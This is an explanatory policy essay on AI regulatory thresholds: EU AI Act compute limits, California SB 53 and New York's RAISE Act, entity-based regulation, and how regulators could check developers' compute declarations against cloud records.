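The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The aim was to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for the regulator to examine properly. The study's forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007, a range too wide to be much help in planning the Commission's staffing.

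A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold apparently still stood at 10²⁵ FLOP in late November.

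The EU kept the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on schedule when it postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

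The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

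### California and New York add company revenue

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a model threshold with a developer threshold. A "frontier developer" is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

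Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about their models and reporting serious incidents.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same two numbers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers by compute costs of more than $100 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. The amended law should take effect on January 1, 2027. It exempts accredited universities doing academic research and requires large frontier developers to file statements with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

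The change from compute costs to revenue matters for start-ups. The June version could have covered a laboratory that had no revenue but spent $250 million of its investors' money on a training run. The amended version would not treat that laboratory as a large developer. A revenue test protects companies that can't afford compliance, but it also exempts some that can easily afford it.

Neither state's threshold adjusts automatically. The Center for Data Innovation points out that SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The Center wants Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on what models can do, partly because legal definitions may otherwise come to differ. Federal policy could also override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy.

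### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI companies, whatever models they train. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year.

They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, a regulator has to decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning after release, every use might count as training. A developer might use a covered model to discover a better design, then train a new model with that design below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

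They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to vet employees who could sabotage its systems, or run hundreds of small models together. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that was good at coding, almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill. But a company-based rule would still have applied because of OpenAI's size.

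Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators supervise a whole bank because its failure can make its safe products risky overnight. They can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI company is more like a bank because it keeps changing and operating its models after release. A law that covers the company can require regular reports on new abilities without first defining what counts as a new model.

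A company can try to stay under a threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that this would be obvious. Their argument is more convincing here than it is for cloud customers, because a cloud provider has to sort through thousands of customers.

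The Trump administration is now considering an industry body with legal force, according to Lawfare, which proposes that its rules bind all frontier developers.

### Arguments for keeping a compute threshold

Most defenses of compute thresholds don't address Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper directly, but they do answer parts of it. In comments on a draft California report, the Institute for Law & AI (2025) agreed that compute thresholds can become obsolete but thought governments could update them, as they do in other fields. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) also calls for a mechanism to update them. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes compute as relatively easy to define and verify.

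Spending is also hard to define. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether the cost of training a model includes salaries and experiments. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) finds no standard method for choosing which activities to count. Under the $1 billion test, Google would have to separate its spending on general-purpose AI research from its spending on recommender system research, although the same engineers and chips may serve both.

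These problems matter little for the largest developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic would exceed $1 billion under almost any accounting method. The test is more likely to fail with developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai, which spend far less than that on research compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a company threshold won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. They say they have no very good answer to this beyond making infrastructure more resilient.

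The table applies four thresholds to the same hypothetical companies, assuming their models are on sale in the EU and California. The customer threshold here is 10²⁵ FLOP billed over nine months and applies only to rented chips.

| Company | Customer threshold | EU threshold for systemic risk | SB 53's full duties | $1 billion R&D test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot on 10,000 rented H100s, trains nothing | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
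| Technology giant, trains a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model on its own chips | Missed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with no revenue and a $900 million R&D budget, trains a 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model on rented chips | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Small developer, trains a very capable 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model on rented chips | Probably covered | Exempt unless designated | Exempt | Exempt |

The customer threshold does best in the last case because it counts the small developer's experiments as well as its final run. If the final run is a quarter of the total or less, the developer buys at least 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This advantage is accidental, and counting all the compute a customer buys also makes the threshold cover the chatbot company.

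### Checking what developers declare

Erben and colleagues' simplest suggestion is to ask a developer for two estimates of its training compute, one based on its hardware and one on the model's size and training data. A regulator could add a third based on electricity use. If a developer reports 115 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens but only enough chip time for 10²⁴ FLOP, at least one figure is wrong.

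The EU could do this now, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand the necessary documents. But honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as implausible only if it were more than about tenfold. A developer could also invent figures that agree with each other.

A cloud provider's records are better evidence because the developer doesn't write them, but they give only an upper limit on the size of a training run.

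Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand records from cloud companies, and about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, which adds to the legal difficulty. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to support their declarations. An honest developer might welcome this, especially if the Commission doubted its figures, but a dishonest one could decline. A voluntary system would therefore work best if refusing led to closer scrutiny.

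### Finding runs that nobody declared

A regulator can't compare two estimates if the developer never submits any. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud providers identify customers above a compute threshold, as in Egan and Heim's scheme. The customer threshold would then be a way to enforce a model threshold. The regulator could ask why a company with enough compute for a large model had declared none, but being identified would not give a customer a developer's duties.

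For companies with their own chips, the regulator could keep a register of large clusters. Some owners announce their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s, and the law could require others to report them. Chip sellers could report large sales too. Erben and colleagues also mention satellite images and energy tracking, but consider intrusive monitoring a last resort.

A register shows who could train a large model, but not who has done so. At 40 percent of peak speed, 350,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just over eight days. Meta could fit such a run between other jobs without visibly changing its hardware.

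Regulators could also estimate a released model's training compute from its test scores. This needs no access to the developer, but improvements in training methods would cause many false alarms. If a model was trained unusually efficiently, as Kimi K2.5 was, a regulator who assumed average efficiency might accuse its developer of hiding most of the training. High scores are a reason to ask questions, but they are weak evidence that the developer made a false declaration.

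Employees may be the best source of information when a company lies consistently. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. Erben and colleagues propose adding secure reporting channels for staff at both developers and cloud companies.

### Checking declarations against cloud records

The most promising combination would have developers and cloud providers each report what they know best. Developers would declare every model above 10²⁶ FLOP and list where they trained it. Cloud providers would report any customer that used more than, for example, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in nine months. Using that much would take an average of about 5,300 H100s over the period and cost roughly $100 million at late November prices, so nearly all customers would go unreported.

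The regulator would compare providers' lists with developers' declarations. The chatbot company with 10,000 H100s would appear on a provider's list without a declaration, but it would have no further duties once it had explained its business. The timing also fits, because Erben and colleagues want developers to notify the regulator when they commit their chips, and that is usually when a cloud provider is preparing for a large order.

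A threshold on models or developers removes the worst consequence of a customer threshold, which is that heavy use alone brings serious duties. It also makes failing to declare a model riskier for developers. If a developer honestly declares a run split across three providers, the regulator gets the full total, even if one provider's share is too small to report. But a developer could still escape by declaring nothing and splitting the run into small enough pieces, unless the regulator adds them up.

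The comparison is much better at finding undeclared developers than at checking an exact number. Suppose a company's bills add up to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and its largest declared model took 8 × 10²⁵. That model accounts for 16 percent of the total, which is normal for a company that does a lot of research. But the same bills could also include a hidden run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To tell which is true, the regulator would need records of individual jobs, such as one that used 29,000 H100s together for 100 days. The provider may have these records, but sharing them would reveal more about the customer's business than a single total would.

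### Adding chip owners and company size

The regulator could close part of the remaining gap by requiring owners of large clusters to report their own use. Google and Meta would then appear on the same list as large cloud customers, but the regulator would still need some way to check their reports independently.

A law could also apply to developers that cross either a compute threshold or a research spending threshold. It would cover the start-up in the table because of its model's compute, and a large company's smaller models because of the company's research budget. SB 53 instead imposes its full duties only on developers with both high compute and high revenue, which keeps the number of covered companies small. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several ways to combine model and developer thresholds, and think a partly model-based trigger could be a sensible intermediate step. The drawbacks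 of an either-or rule are that it would cover more companies and create two definitions to dispute instead of one.

None of these additions reliably covers the small developer with a very capable model. Its training run is below the declaration threshold, its budget is below $1 billion, and its total cloud use might stay below 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the providers' reporting cutoff were lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, they would probably have to report the developer, along with every other customer who spends about $21 million on H100s in nine months.

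The EU's power to designate models by their abilities is the best available backup to a compute threshold. Erben and colleagues rely on it when they argue that the threshold can rise without giving up oversight of smaller models. But the Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it, and by then the developer may have released the model for anyone to download.
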